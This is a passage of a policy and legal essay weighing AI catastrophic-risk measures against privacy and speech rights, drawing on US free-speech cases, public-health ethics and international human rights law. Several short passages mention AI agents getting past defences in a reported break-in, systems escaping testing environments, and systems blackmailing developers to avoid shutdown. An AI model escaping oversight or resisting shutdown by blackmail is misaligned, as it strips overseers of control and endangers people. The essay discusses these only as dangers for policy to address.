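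The EU directive protects a lab employee who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The American bill would leave her unprotected in both cases. Companies fairly object that their competitors can read whatever a newspaper publishes. A narrower rule could protect her for telling the public that a danger exists and that officials have ignored it, but not for publishing model weights or instructions. She would have to be careful about what she disclosed, and some readers would not believe her without the details.

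None of these channels will work if the insider threat team can see who uses them. A laboratory could exempt messages to the regulator from monitoring and limit them to, say, one megabyte. That is enough for a long complaint, but a thief would need a million such messages to send a terabyte of weights. A thief could still describe a secret technique in a single page, so whoever reads the messages would need a clearance.

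## Choosing the least restrictive measure that works

An AI company can protect its model weights by reading an employee's messages or by limiting how much data she can take off the company's computers. If the limit works as well, hardly anyone would defend reading the messages. Among the measures that achieve an aim to the required degree, a government or company should use the one that infringes people's rights least, which lawyers call the least restrictive means. Even someone who judges measures only by expected value can accept this rule, since an intrusion that achieves nothing extra does harm for no benefit. It is harder to decide what to do when the milder measure works slightly less well.

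### The rule in court and in public health

American courts apply the least-restrictive-means rule, as part of strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned imperfectly scrambled cable channels, on which children might glimpse sex scenes their parents hadn't paid for. Congress told cable companies to scramble these channels fully or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and most chose the night hours. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 because households could already ask their cable company to block a channel for free.

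Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked for blocking. The government took this as evidence that blocking on request didn't work. The Court thought that parents might not have heard of the option, or that the problem might be smaller than Congress believed. It held that the government had to prove the milder measure ineffective, and that blocking didn't have to "go perfectly every time".

In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that set fines and prison terms for commercial websites that posted material harmful to minors without checking visitors' ages. The Court kept the law on hold because filtering software on home computers might protect children at least as well. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the government must show that an alternative is less effective, not just that it has flaws. He also refused to ask whether the law added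 something to existing protections, since almost any restriction would pass that test. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that families already had filters and children were still seeing pornography, so the Court should ask whether age checks would help further.

In both cases the milder measure prevailed because the government hadn't proved it was less effective. If the government had proved even a modest gap in effectiveness, the rule would have supported the milder measure much less. The rule also applies only under strict scrutiny. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, using a more lenient test that doesn't require the least restrictive means.

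Public health officials face similar choices when they quarantine people or collect medical records. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, set five conditions for a policy that infringes liberty, privacy or another moral consideration. It must probably work, its benefits must outweigh what it infringes, it must be necessary, it must infringe as little as possible, and officials must justify it publicly. For example, if paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works as well as locking them up, officials should pay them. People who favour force need good reasons to think it necessary, though they often don't have to try the gentler policy first. Childress and colleagues explain in a note that they wanted to avoid a purely utilitarian approach, under which a policy would only have to work and have benefits greater than its drawbacks.

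Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that necessity and least infringement are the same condition, and that it applies only to choices between equally effective policies. Suppose an education campaign produces 10 units of benefit with a moral burden of 1, and quarantine produces 20 units with a burden of 10. Because the benefits differ, the condition can't be used to choose between them. Another public health ethicist, Nancy Kass, would have officials choose the less burdensome policy if this does not "significantly" reduce the benefits. Her rule can be applied when the benefits differ slightly, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is significant.

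### A gap of two percentage points

In the earlier example, AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A government could audit a few developers, identify every cloud customer, or monitor all computers. Each scheme below includes the ones above it, and the figures are invented.

| Scheme | People affected | Share of the danger removed | Expected lives saved |
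|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of a few developers | 20,000 employees | 85% | 68 million |
| Audits and identification of cloud customers | 2 million more | 90% | 72 million |
| Both of these and monitoring of all computers | About 5 billion more | 92% | 73.6 million |

Monitoring all computers adds two percentage points, which on 80 million expected deaths saves 1.6 million expected lives. Anyone who counts expected lives would therefore judge the broadest scheme more effective than the next broadest, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the narrower one. Even a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point amounts to 8,000 expected lives, and a millionth of a percentage point amounts to nearly one. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count too, a gap of two percentage points amounts to two trillion expected lives.

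Two real measures will almost never be equally effective. With stakes this high, even a small difference in effectiveness would decide the choice, so the rule of preferring the less restrictive measure would almost never apply unless its defenders can explain why a small difference should sometimes be ignored.

### Keeping the rule useful

Before comparing measures, a government could decide how much safety it requires. If the goal is to cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.15%, audits are enough, and the government has no reason to go further. One precedent is from 1986, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk that someone living nearby will be killed suddenly in an accident.

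But the goal then determines which measure is chosen. A goal of 0.1% would require identifying cloud customers, and a goal of 0.09% would require monitoring every computer. Someone who reasons by expected value will ask why the government should stop at 0.15% when it could save another 5.6 million expected lives. A fair answer is that societies routinely accept less than maximum safety, for example by setting speed limits above walking pace. Still, officials who already want to monitor everyone could choose a goal that only monitoring meets. Requiring them to announce the goal before anyone estimates what each measure would achieve would help.

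Courts sometimes deal with small gaps in effectiveness by ignoring unsupported estimates. In *Playboy*, a government expert calculated that 29.5 million children might be exposed to the badly scrambled channels, but nobody had checked this with a survey. The trial court discounted the figure, and the Supreme Court agreed, adding that in a draw "the tie goes to free expression". *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, similarly argues that AI forecasters have no comparable past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. If the chance of catastrophe is a guess, an estimate that one measure would remove 90% of it and another 92% is even more speculative.

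A defender of expected value can answer that an uncertain advantage still counts. If monitoring might be anywhere from zero to four percentage points better, with each figure equally likely, it is two points better on average. Allen and Selgelid also doubt that supporters of a restriction should always bear the burden of proof, because delaying an effective measure does harm too. But the danger of permanent tyranny is just as uncertain, and if tyranny is as bad as extinction, an added 1 in 5,000 chance of it would cancel the whole gain.

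Discounting weak estimates stops working if someone produces strong ones, but a separate test of proportionality would still apply. Under that test, a measure's benefit must be worth its intrusion even when nothing milder works as well. Childress and colleagues make this one of their five conditions, and many courts that apply human rights treaties use a version of it. Breyer came close to it in his *Playboy* dissent, where he asked whether a law's harm to speech was out of proportion to its benefits.

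The test is most useful when officials apply it to each added intrusion separately. In the example, identifying cloud customers saves 4 million more expected lives and affects 2 million more people, or two lives for every person affected. Monitoring every computer saves 1.6 million more and affects 5 billion more people, or about one life for every 3,000 people affected. An official who looked only at the total of 73.6 million expected lives saved would miss that the audits alone account for 68 million.

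Whether a measure is proportionate also depends on how much weight privacy gets. If lost privacy is just another harm to be weighed, monitoring all computers is still worthwhile unless it is as bad for each person as a 1 in 3,000 chance of death. A rights-based test has to give privacy more weight than that, and Childress and colleagues say that nobody can fix such weights in advance. It seems reasonable to say that identifying cloud customers passes in this example and monitoring everyone fails, but that is a judgement about how much privacy matters, and someone could disagree without having miscalculated.

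### From liability to bans

In the debate over trans fats in food, which Allen and Selgelid discuss, the bioethicist David Resnik ranked policies from least to most restrictive: education, labelling, taxes, quality standards and bans. AI measures can be ranked in a roughly similar way. California already has some of the milder ones. Since January 2026, a company sued there over harm involving its AI has not been able to argue in its defence that the AI acted autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that in September the state's governor signed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits.

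| Measure | What it demands | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Paying for harm afterwards | Companies that cause harm, and customers who pay higher prices |
| Disclosure | Publishing facts about models or safety plans | Developers |
| Incident reporting | Telling officials about accidents and near misses | Developers, and users whose conversations appear in the reports |
| Outside audits | Letting outsiders examine models, records and security | Developers and their staff |
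| Release approval | Waiting for permission | Developers, and people who would have used the model |
| Monitoring | Giving up privacy continuously | Laboratory staff or cloud customers, and nearly everyone if it covers home computers |
| Bans | Giving up the activity | Researchers, companies and everyone who would have benefited |

The order is only approximate because severity depends on the details. Allen and Selgelid point out that a 1,000,000% tax on sugary drinks would effectively be a ban. Similarly, unlimited liability might close a small developer that could easily have passed an audit. The number of people a measure burdens matters as well as how heavily it burdens each of them. A ban on one specific kind of training might affect ten companies, whereas monitoring cloud customers could affect millions of people, most of whom have nothing to do with advanced AI.

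A government can also use several measures at once. Allen and Selgelid would apply the least restrictive measure rule only to measures with the same specific goal. Audits are meant to find dangerous models at known companies, while customer checks are meant to find secret projects elsewhere, so a government need not drop the customer checks just because audits are milder.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

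Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should mostly avoid the restrictive end of this list. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They doubt that governments can enforce such limits, because many people know how to build these models and the cost of building them keeps falling. They also worry that nonproliferation would leave a few companies in control, so that one company's failure could harm everyone.

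Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent harm, limit it and recover from it, whoever has the technology. For example, a model asked to write an email that tricks an employee into giving away her password may be unable to detect the fraud, because the text looks like any other office email. But an email filter can still catch the fraud when the message arrives, or a web browser can catch it when the employee clicks on a link. They also favour reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and helping defenders to use AI themselves.

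Most of these policies infringe hardly anyone's rights, so a government that follows the least-restrictive rule should try them first. Whether they are enough depends partly on what AI turns out to be like. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI and its largest effects to take decades, which would leave time to build defences.

The main objection to relying on resilience is that it may fail against a system more capable than its defenders. An attacker that has to get past five independent defences, each of which works 90% of the time, succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. A more capable system that can beat each defence half the time succeeds about once in 32. It might also find a weakness that all five share, in which case having five would help very little. Recovery is also impossible after extinction.

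Defenders will have AI too, which helps if theirs is about as good as the attacker's and does what they want. Both conditions could fail if the danger is a loss of control over the most capable systems. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't show which view is right, because the agents got past the defences but did limited harm. Better defences are worth having on either view, so the disagreement is about whether a government also needs to restrict who can build the most dangerous models.

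### Rights objections to a mild measure

Even disclosure requirements, which don't stop anyone from speaking, have been challenged on rights grounds. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. In a filing quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company called it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap. xAI also argued that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

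The First Amendment generally bars the government from forcing people to say things, but it protects companies less when they are giving customers information about a product. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three possible tests for laws that compel speech. Such a law rarely survives strict scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures, and most laws pass it.

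On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training data law. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the required summaries were commercial speech because the law helps people decide which company's model to use. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the strict scrutiny xAI had asked for. The trade secret claim failed at this stage because xAI hadn't said precisely enough what its secrets were, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

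Bernal thought it was too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. So a question similar to the least-restrictive one arises even here. California could have asked for a confidential report to a regulator, which would protect xAI's secrets better. But that wouldn't help a customer choose between models, so it is a real alternative only if the aim is to inform officials.

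The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, and the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Some legal experts fear that a ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undo AI transparency laws generally (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

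Laws about catastrophic risk may be more vulnerable in court than AB 2013. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring online services to report on the risks they posed to children, because it made companies give opinions. Courts have also struck down compulsory cancer warnings about chemicals whose dangers scientists dispute. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which are also disputed. The disclosures from which the public would learn most about safety could therefore be the hardest to defend in court.

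xAI's speech objection seems weak as a moral complaint, because a company that has to state some facts about its product can still say anything else it likes, including criticizing the law. The complaint about trade secrets has more substance, although it concerns property more than speech. Both complaints are far less serious than a researcher's objection to prison for publishing a proof.

### Measures that wait for evidence

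A government can prepare a strict measure now and use it only if evidence shows that milder ones are not enough. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that customers can't easily get that help from it. The approach restricts nobody until the danger appears. People who disagree about how likely the danger is may still agree on what evidence would justify acting.

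The evidence may come too late. Suppose there is a 10% chance that home computers will become able to train models that could kill everyone, and that a test would reveal this in time in 80% of those cases. If the government waits for the test, it spares everyone from monitoring in the 90% of cases where the danger never arises, assuming no false alarms. But in 2% of cases it acts too late. If acting too late meant extinction, that 2% chance would amount to 160 million expected deaths, and the expected-value argument would favour monitoring everyone today.

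A trigger that works perfectly can also come too late. Suppose a government needs a year to set up screening of DNA orders, and starts when a closed model first proves able to help an amateur make a deadly germ. If open models still trail closed ones by three to eight months, an open model could have the same ability for four to nine months before the screening is ready. The government could respond to an earlier warning sign, but earlier signs produce more false alarms. Childress and colleagues' standard helps a little, because it doesn't require a milder measure to have failed first.

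Officials can make some preparations that intrude on hardly anyone, such as drafting the law, training inspectors, and deciding which court will review the evidence and when the powers will expire. A register of everyone who owns a powerful computer, or a network of cameras that someone could later turn on, is much more dangerous and comes closer to what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

Preparation also affects which measures will count as least restrictive later. If automated auditors that preserve privacy aren't ready when an alarm comes, officials could honestly say that nothing milder than tracking researchers was available. In *Ashcroft*, Kennedy favoured filters partly because Congress could encourage people to develop and use them. Breyer objected that almost any alternative might work if the government spent enough on it. He was right that a court can't rely on technology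 that doesn't exist, but a government that had years of warning and never funded the milder tool would have a poor excuse for using the harsher one.

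## The tests of international human rights law

American courts require the least restrictive means only for certain limits on speech. International human rights law has a similar rule for both speech and privacy, and adds several other tests. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions and the freedom to seek, receive and share information.

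According to *The Tradition of Human Rights Limitation Conditions and Safeguards in International Law*, a briefing for negotiators of a UN cybercrime treaty, 173 states have joined the Covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors their compliance and publishes interpretations that carry weight but don't bind states as the treaty does. The Covenant has limited force in the two countries that lead in AI. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. European states have also joined the European Convention on Human Rights and must obey the judgments of its court in Strasbourg.

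### Which rights can give way

Some rights in the Covenant allow no exceptions. A government may not torture a laboratory employee to find out where she has hidden a dangerous model, even if everyone's life depends on it. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which a group of legal experts drafted, rule out torture "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation". This is stricter than the position of Nozick, who left open whether his side constraints would still hold in a catastrophe.

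The right to hold an opinion is also absolute, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). A state may not punish an engineer, or take away her other rights, for believing that someone should build superintelligence. This rule would matter in vetting laboratory staff, since officials might treat the belief itself as a security risk.

Most of the proposed AI measures affect privacy, freedom of expression or both. A state may limit these rights only if it passes every test, so doing very well on one test can't make up for failing another. This differs from an expected-value calculation, in which saving enough expected lives can make up for anything.

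### From clear law to safeguards

A restriction on a right needs a basis in law that people can read and understand. The UN Human Rights Committee requires a law restricting expression to be precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it, and not to give officials unlimited discretion. The Sanders-Casar bill would have trouble meeting the requirement of precision, because a researcher can't easily adjust her behaviour to a ban on systems with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. A ban on training runs above a stated number of operations would be much clearer.

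Secret surveillance needs especially clear law, because people can't object to what they don't know about. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the Romanian intelligence service kept a file that wrongly described a man as a former member of a fascist movement, apparently because it had confused him with someone of the same name. The Strasbourg court found a violation because Romanian law didn't define what information the service could collect, about whom, or how long it could keep it.

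The state also needs a legitimate aim, which under Article 19 can be protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Preventing mass death easily qualifies, but gaining a lead over China may not, because the Siracusa Principles limit national security to protecting a nation's existence, territory or independence against force or the threat of force. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* warns governments not to use the "race" in AI as a pretext for measures that disregard rights.

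Under the Siracusa Principles, a state may limit a right only for the purpose stated in the law that allows the limit. If American officials wanted to search their chip-export records for dangerous training runs, they would therefore need a law that stated that purpose.

A limit is necessary only if it answers a pressing need and nothing less intrusive would do. For expression, paragraph 35 of General Comment 34 adds that the state must describe the precise threat and show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The Human Rights Committee drew this from the case of Hak-Chul Shin, a painter whom South Korea convicted over a picture of rice farmers that it thought flattered North Korea. The Committee found a violation in 2004 because the government had never explained what specific threat the painting posed.

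As in American law, the state could justify suppressing a tested procedure for making a deadly germ much more easily than a paper on training AI faster, and it would have to justify suppressing each paper separately. The Committee also thinks that secrecy laws should not generally cover scientific progress.

The next test is proportionality, which requires the benefit to be worth the loss. Under this test, a greater danger justifies a greater intrusion, so the number of lives at stake matters. But under the Siracusa Principles a limit may not destroy the essence of a right, and the Committee insists that freedom must remain the norm and restriction the exception. If everyone wore a camera all day, including at home, little, if anything, would seem to remain of the right to privacy. The rule against destroying the essence of a right is the closest these tests come to a side constraint.

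Finally, people need protection against abuse, including a way to challenge the measure and get a remedy. The state bears the burden of justifying the limit. For privacy, the Committee adds that a designated authority must decide on interferences case by case. Read literally, that would forbid software that scans everybody's messages by default, since nobody decides to scan any particular person's messages. The European court has been more permissive.

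### Secret surveillance in Strasbourg

*Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978) concerned a law that let the German authorities open people's letters and listen to their telephone calls, sometimes without ever telling them. Five German lawyers challenged it. They couldn't show that anyone had spied on them, but the court heard their case because secret surveillance might otherwise escape review. It accepted that a democracy may need such powers, but warned that they could destroy democracy "on the ground of defending it".

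The lawyers lost because the German law was fairly narrow. Officials needed factual grounds for suspecting someone of planning or committing certain serious crimes, each order lasted at most three months unless renewed, and an independent commission supervised the system. The law did not allow exploratory surveillance. *Klass* would therefore support reading an employee's messages if there were evidence that she was stealing model weights, but not reading her colleagues' messages to find out whether any of them might be stealing weights too.

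In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), two members of a watchdog organisation challenged the powers of an anti-terrorism police unit. With the justice minister's approval, the unit could secretly search and bug homes, open letters and read electronic messages. The court held that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary in general to safeguard democratic institutions, and strictly necessary in the individual operation to obtain vital intelligence.

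Hungary's law failed this test. The police could ask to watch a "range of persons" without showing that those people had any connection to terrorism, and a politician approved the requests. An AI safety agency would face the same objection if it asked a minister for permission to monitor all machine-learning researchers. It would need to explain what connected those researchers to a danger, and their profession would probably not be enough.

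*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) is much more helpful to governments. It followed Edward Snowden's revelations that British intelligence was collecting huge quantities of international communications and searching them for items such as particular email addresses. The court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, allowed this kind of bulk interception in principle. It reasoned that the practice is mainly meant to prevent harm and discover unknown threats, so requiring prior suspicion of an individual makes less sense than in a criminal investigation.

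The British system still violated the right to privacy. A minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, the applications did not specify the categories of search term the agency would use, and nobody had to give prior approval for search terms linked to a particular person. The court wanted safeguards at every stage, from the collection of messages to the use of what analysts found.

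The judges also thought that a computer interfered with privacy as soon as it intercepted a message, but only slightly if it discarded the message at once. The interference became more serious as analysts searched, read and kept messages. On this view, and contrary to what Macnish and Königs think, an automated scanner at a laboratory would infringe an employee's privacy before any human saw a match, though perhaps only slightly.

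A government could therefore argue for scanning international traffic for stolen model weights, provided that an independent body approved the search terms and someone could investigate complaints. The judgment is a poor precedent for wearable cameras, because it concerned communications, mostly international ones, and people whose emails are intercepted can still talk privately at home. The court has also continued to set limits on surveillance. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it found a violation where Russia required internet services to store all users' messages for months and to help the authorities decrypt them.

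### The duty to protect life

A government that wants strong AI measures can also cite human rights. Article 6 of the Covenant forbids states from taking life arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats that the state did not create. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states therefore have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, including AI that private companies develop.

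They first argue that a state's duty to protect life covers threats that don't come from a person. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for failing to protect a town from mudslides, so the duty should also cover an AI system outside anyone's control. A state may also be responsible if activities on its territory kill people elsewhere, which matters because nearly everyone an American or Chinese system might kill lives in another country.

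Druzin and colleagues then have to show that states must act before the danger is close. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the court said that police must act when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. Few AI dangers would meet that test. But the court has applied a less demanding one when an activity is dangerous to the public in general. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), experts had warned that methane could explode at a rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul. The authorities did too little, and an explosion and landslide killed 39 people. The court held that states must regulate how such activities are licensed, run and supervised. The Human Rights Committee says the duty to protect life extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies.

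Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle to address scientific disagreement about whether the danger exists. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Vanuatu's ambassador made the case for not waiting during the climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues think the principle now extends beyond the environment, because treaties and courts have also applied it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They conclude that states must continuously assess the risks of AI, pass laws against them and cooperate with each other.

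Their critics reply that AI's benefits are fairly certain and its existential risk is speculative, so the benefits should take priority. Druzin and colleagues answer that "cost-effective" means choosing the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, which does not require showing that this protection's benefits exceed its costs. They add that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, supports a version of it for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

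The argument is weakest where it extends precaution beyond the environment. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. The right-to-life cases also involved dangers that nobody disputed, such as exploding methane.

Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat to life need not be imminent. The Human Rights Committee considered whether rising seas would threaten the lives of Torres Strait Islanders in ten to fifteen years, but its majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. The Committee did find violations of their rights to family, home and culture. The case suggests that the duty to protect life requires rather little while time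 remains, which is a problem for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe will come without clear warning.

These objections still leave states with a modest duty to investigate the danger and supervise the companies that may be creating it, since even the sceptics can't rule it out. Druzin and colleagues favour a stronger version, under which developers would have to prove that their systems are safe. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support.

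### Does a duty to act permit more?

If states do have this duty, doing nothing would be unlawful, but that wouldn't make surveillance lawful. *Osman* concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police should have stopped the teacher earlier. The court found no breach of the duty, and added that police must protect life within the limits on their powers, including those that protect privacy.

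The duty gives a state a legitimate aim and strengthens its case when a court judges proportionality, but it can't make a vague law clear or show that a milder measure would fail. A state may usually choose how to fulfil the duty, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what form AI regulation should take. If audits and licensing would protect people adequately, the duty gives no reason to monitor everyone. If only universal monitoring would work, the right to life conflicts with the right to privacy, and the duty alone doesn't settle which should prevail.

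Precaution, which means acting without waiting for proof, also seems to clash with the requirement that a state show a direct and immediate connection between expression and threat. A state could respect both principles by regulating chips, training and laboratories on uncertain evidence, while requiring better evidence before it restricts expression. But it would then have no remedy if dangerous research spread mainly through papers, as Scher and colleagues fear.

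The precautionary principle applies to measures for preventing AI catastrophe as well as to AI itself. A permanent surveillance system might do irreversible damage, and nobody can be scientifically certain that it won't. Sunstein objected that a strong version of the principle is paralysing because it forbids both regulation and inaction. Anyone who invokes the principle against AI has to explain why it doesn't apply equally to a state that puts a camera in every home.

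Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for limits on AI systems themselves in a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He said advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and urged the countries where it is being developed to agree on things it must never be permitted to do. He considers a system "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. He also asked for independent verification and complained that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI.

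Such a red line would restrict a few companies and burden the public much less than surveillance would. It could also be reasonably clear, because investigators can check whether a system has escaped from a test. Verification could still intrude on people if inspectors read customers' code. The Council can't bind states. The Next Web points out that the EU's existing prohibitions apply to what people do with AI and don't limit a system's capabilities. They cover practices such as social scoring, collecting facial images indiscriminately and, with exceptions, identifying people in public in real time, some of which might be useful to a government that wanted to watch everyone.

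### Declaring an emergency

A government whose plan fails the ordinary tests may be tempted to declare an emergency. Article 4 of the Covenant allows derogation, a formal and temporary suspension of some duties, when a public emergency "threatens the life of the nation". The government declares the emergency itself, following its own constitution, and must immediately tell the other states through the UN Secretary-General what it has suspended and why. The Siracusa Principles call for the legislature to review the government's judgement promptly and regularly, and the Human Rights Committee can disagree with it.

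Even in an emergency, a state may suspend rights, or "derogate" from them, only as far as the situation strictly requires. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains that derogation is generally unnecessary in events such as natural catastrophes and major industrial accidents, because ordinary limits on rights are sufficient. A state can suspend much of the right to privacy, but never the ban on torture or the rule that criminal laws must be clear and must already exist when a person acts. A vague criminal ban on AI research would therefore be unlawful in any emergency.

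Future dangers are harder to classify. Under the Siracusa Principles, the danger must be actual or imminent, and a government may not act on a mere "apprehension of potential danger". The Strasbourg court has been somewhat less strict. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court accepted that there was an emergency although no such attack had yet happened in Britain, because a state need not wait for a disaster before responding. The court still ruled against Britain, because detaining foreigners while leaving equally dangerous citizens free was disproportionate.

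An AI system that was shutting down power stations across a country would clearly be an emergency. The Hugging Face break-in was not an emergency, because it didn't threaten a whole population. A forecast that some company will build an uncontrollable system within ten years would not qualify either, even under the European approach, which was applied to a threat from an organisation that had just killed thousands of people. A credible report that a company is weeks away from completing such a system is a harder case. The threat might well count as imminent, but the government would need evidence about the system and could probably deal with the threat by stopping one company.

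The Committee also requires derogations to be temporary and says that the state's main objective must be a return to normal. But the danger from AI could last for as long as people know how to train it. The Strasbourg court observed in the British case that it had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, though a long one may make the response harder to justify. Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. By the time it ended two years later, Parliament had put modified versions of several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

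People may accept the suspension of a right because they expect to get it back. If the emergency never ends, they have lost the right, and the government has avoided the ordinary tests by calling the change temporary. The cheap, world-destroying technology that Bostrom imagines would be an especially hard case, because the danger could be immediate and permanent. A government might lawfully start emergency surveillance under Article 4, but the article was not designed to let it continue for a century.

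### Five measures under the tests

The verdicts below assume that a legislature has passed a proper law and that the evidence of catastrophic AI risk is about as good as it was in late 2026. They are predictions of how these tests would apply, because no international court has ruled on any of the measures as a way of preventing an AI catastrophe.

| Measure | Verdict | Main reason | Point on which it turns |
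|---|---|---|---|
| Universal surveillance with wearable cameras | Fails | It leaves almost nothing of privacy and watches people with no connection to a threat | Whether a danger is proven and imminent, and nothing narrower would stop it |
| Identifying large cloud customers | Probably passes | It reveals little about each customer | Who may search the records, and for what purpose |
| A general ban on AI capabilities research | Fails | Most papers have no direct and immediate connection to a catastrophe | Whether the ban covers only specific, dangerous instructions |
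| A ban on releasing open-weight models | Uncertain | Release can't be undone, but many models add little danger | Evidence about what the particular model makes possible |
| Licensing the largest developers | Probably passes | States may have to supervise dangerous activities | Whether the conditions are public and achievable, with reasons and an appeal for anyone refused |

*Breyer v. Germany* (2020) is a useful precedent for rules that identify customers. German law made telephone companies record the names and addresses of people who bought prepaid SIM cards, nearly all of whom were innocent. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law because the records contained little personal information and the law limited who could use them. An AI scheme that applied only to very large amounts of computing power would affect far fewer people. The scheme would be harder to justify if the register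 also listed what each customer was working on, or if it extended to home computers. The Global Network Initiative warns that tracing chips could compromise privacy if it made people's own devices trackable.

Whether restrictions on open models pass these tests depends partly on whether model weights count as expression. The Human Rights Committee reads the Covenant as protecting all forms of expression and the means of spreading them, including electronic ones, but it hasn't ruled on weights. If weights do count, the Committee's approach could conflict with American law, which favours rules that apply regardless of content. The Committee generally wants restrictions on online communication to target specific content, and it rejects generic bans on sites and systems. A broad rule written to satisfy American judges might therefore be harder to defend under the Covenant.

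Licensing raises a similar problem if officials use it to control what models output. The UN Human Rights Committee rejects general licensing of journalists, but accepts licences for broadcasters if the criteria are objective, clear, transparent and non-discriminatory. An AI licence could meet that standard if it required a company to guard its model weights and test for dangerous abilities, but not if it required the company's chatbot to support the government.

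The June 2026 order against Anthropic would probably have failed these tests, if only because the government had published no conditions for a licence. But neither the company nor the Canadian engineer who lost access to its models could have asked the Committee to decide, because the United States has never accepted the Covenant's complaints procedure, which is open only to individuals.
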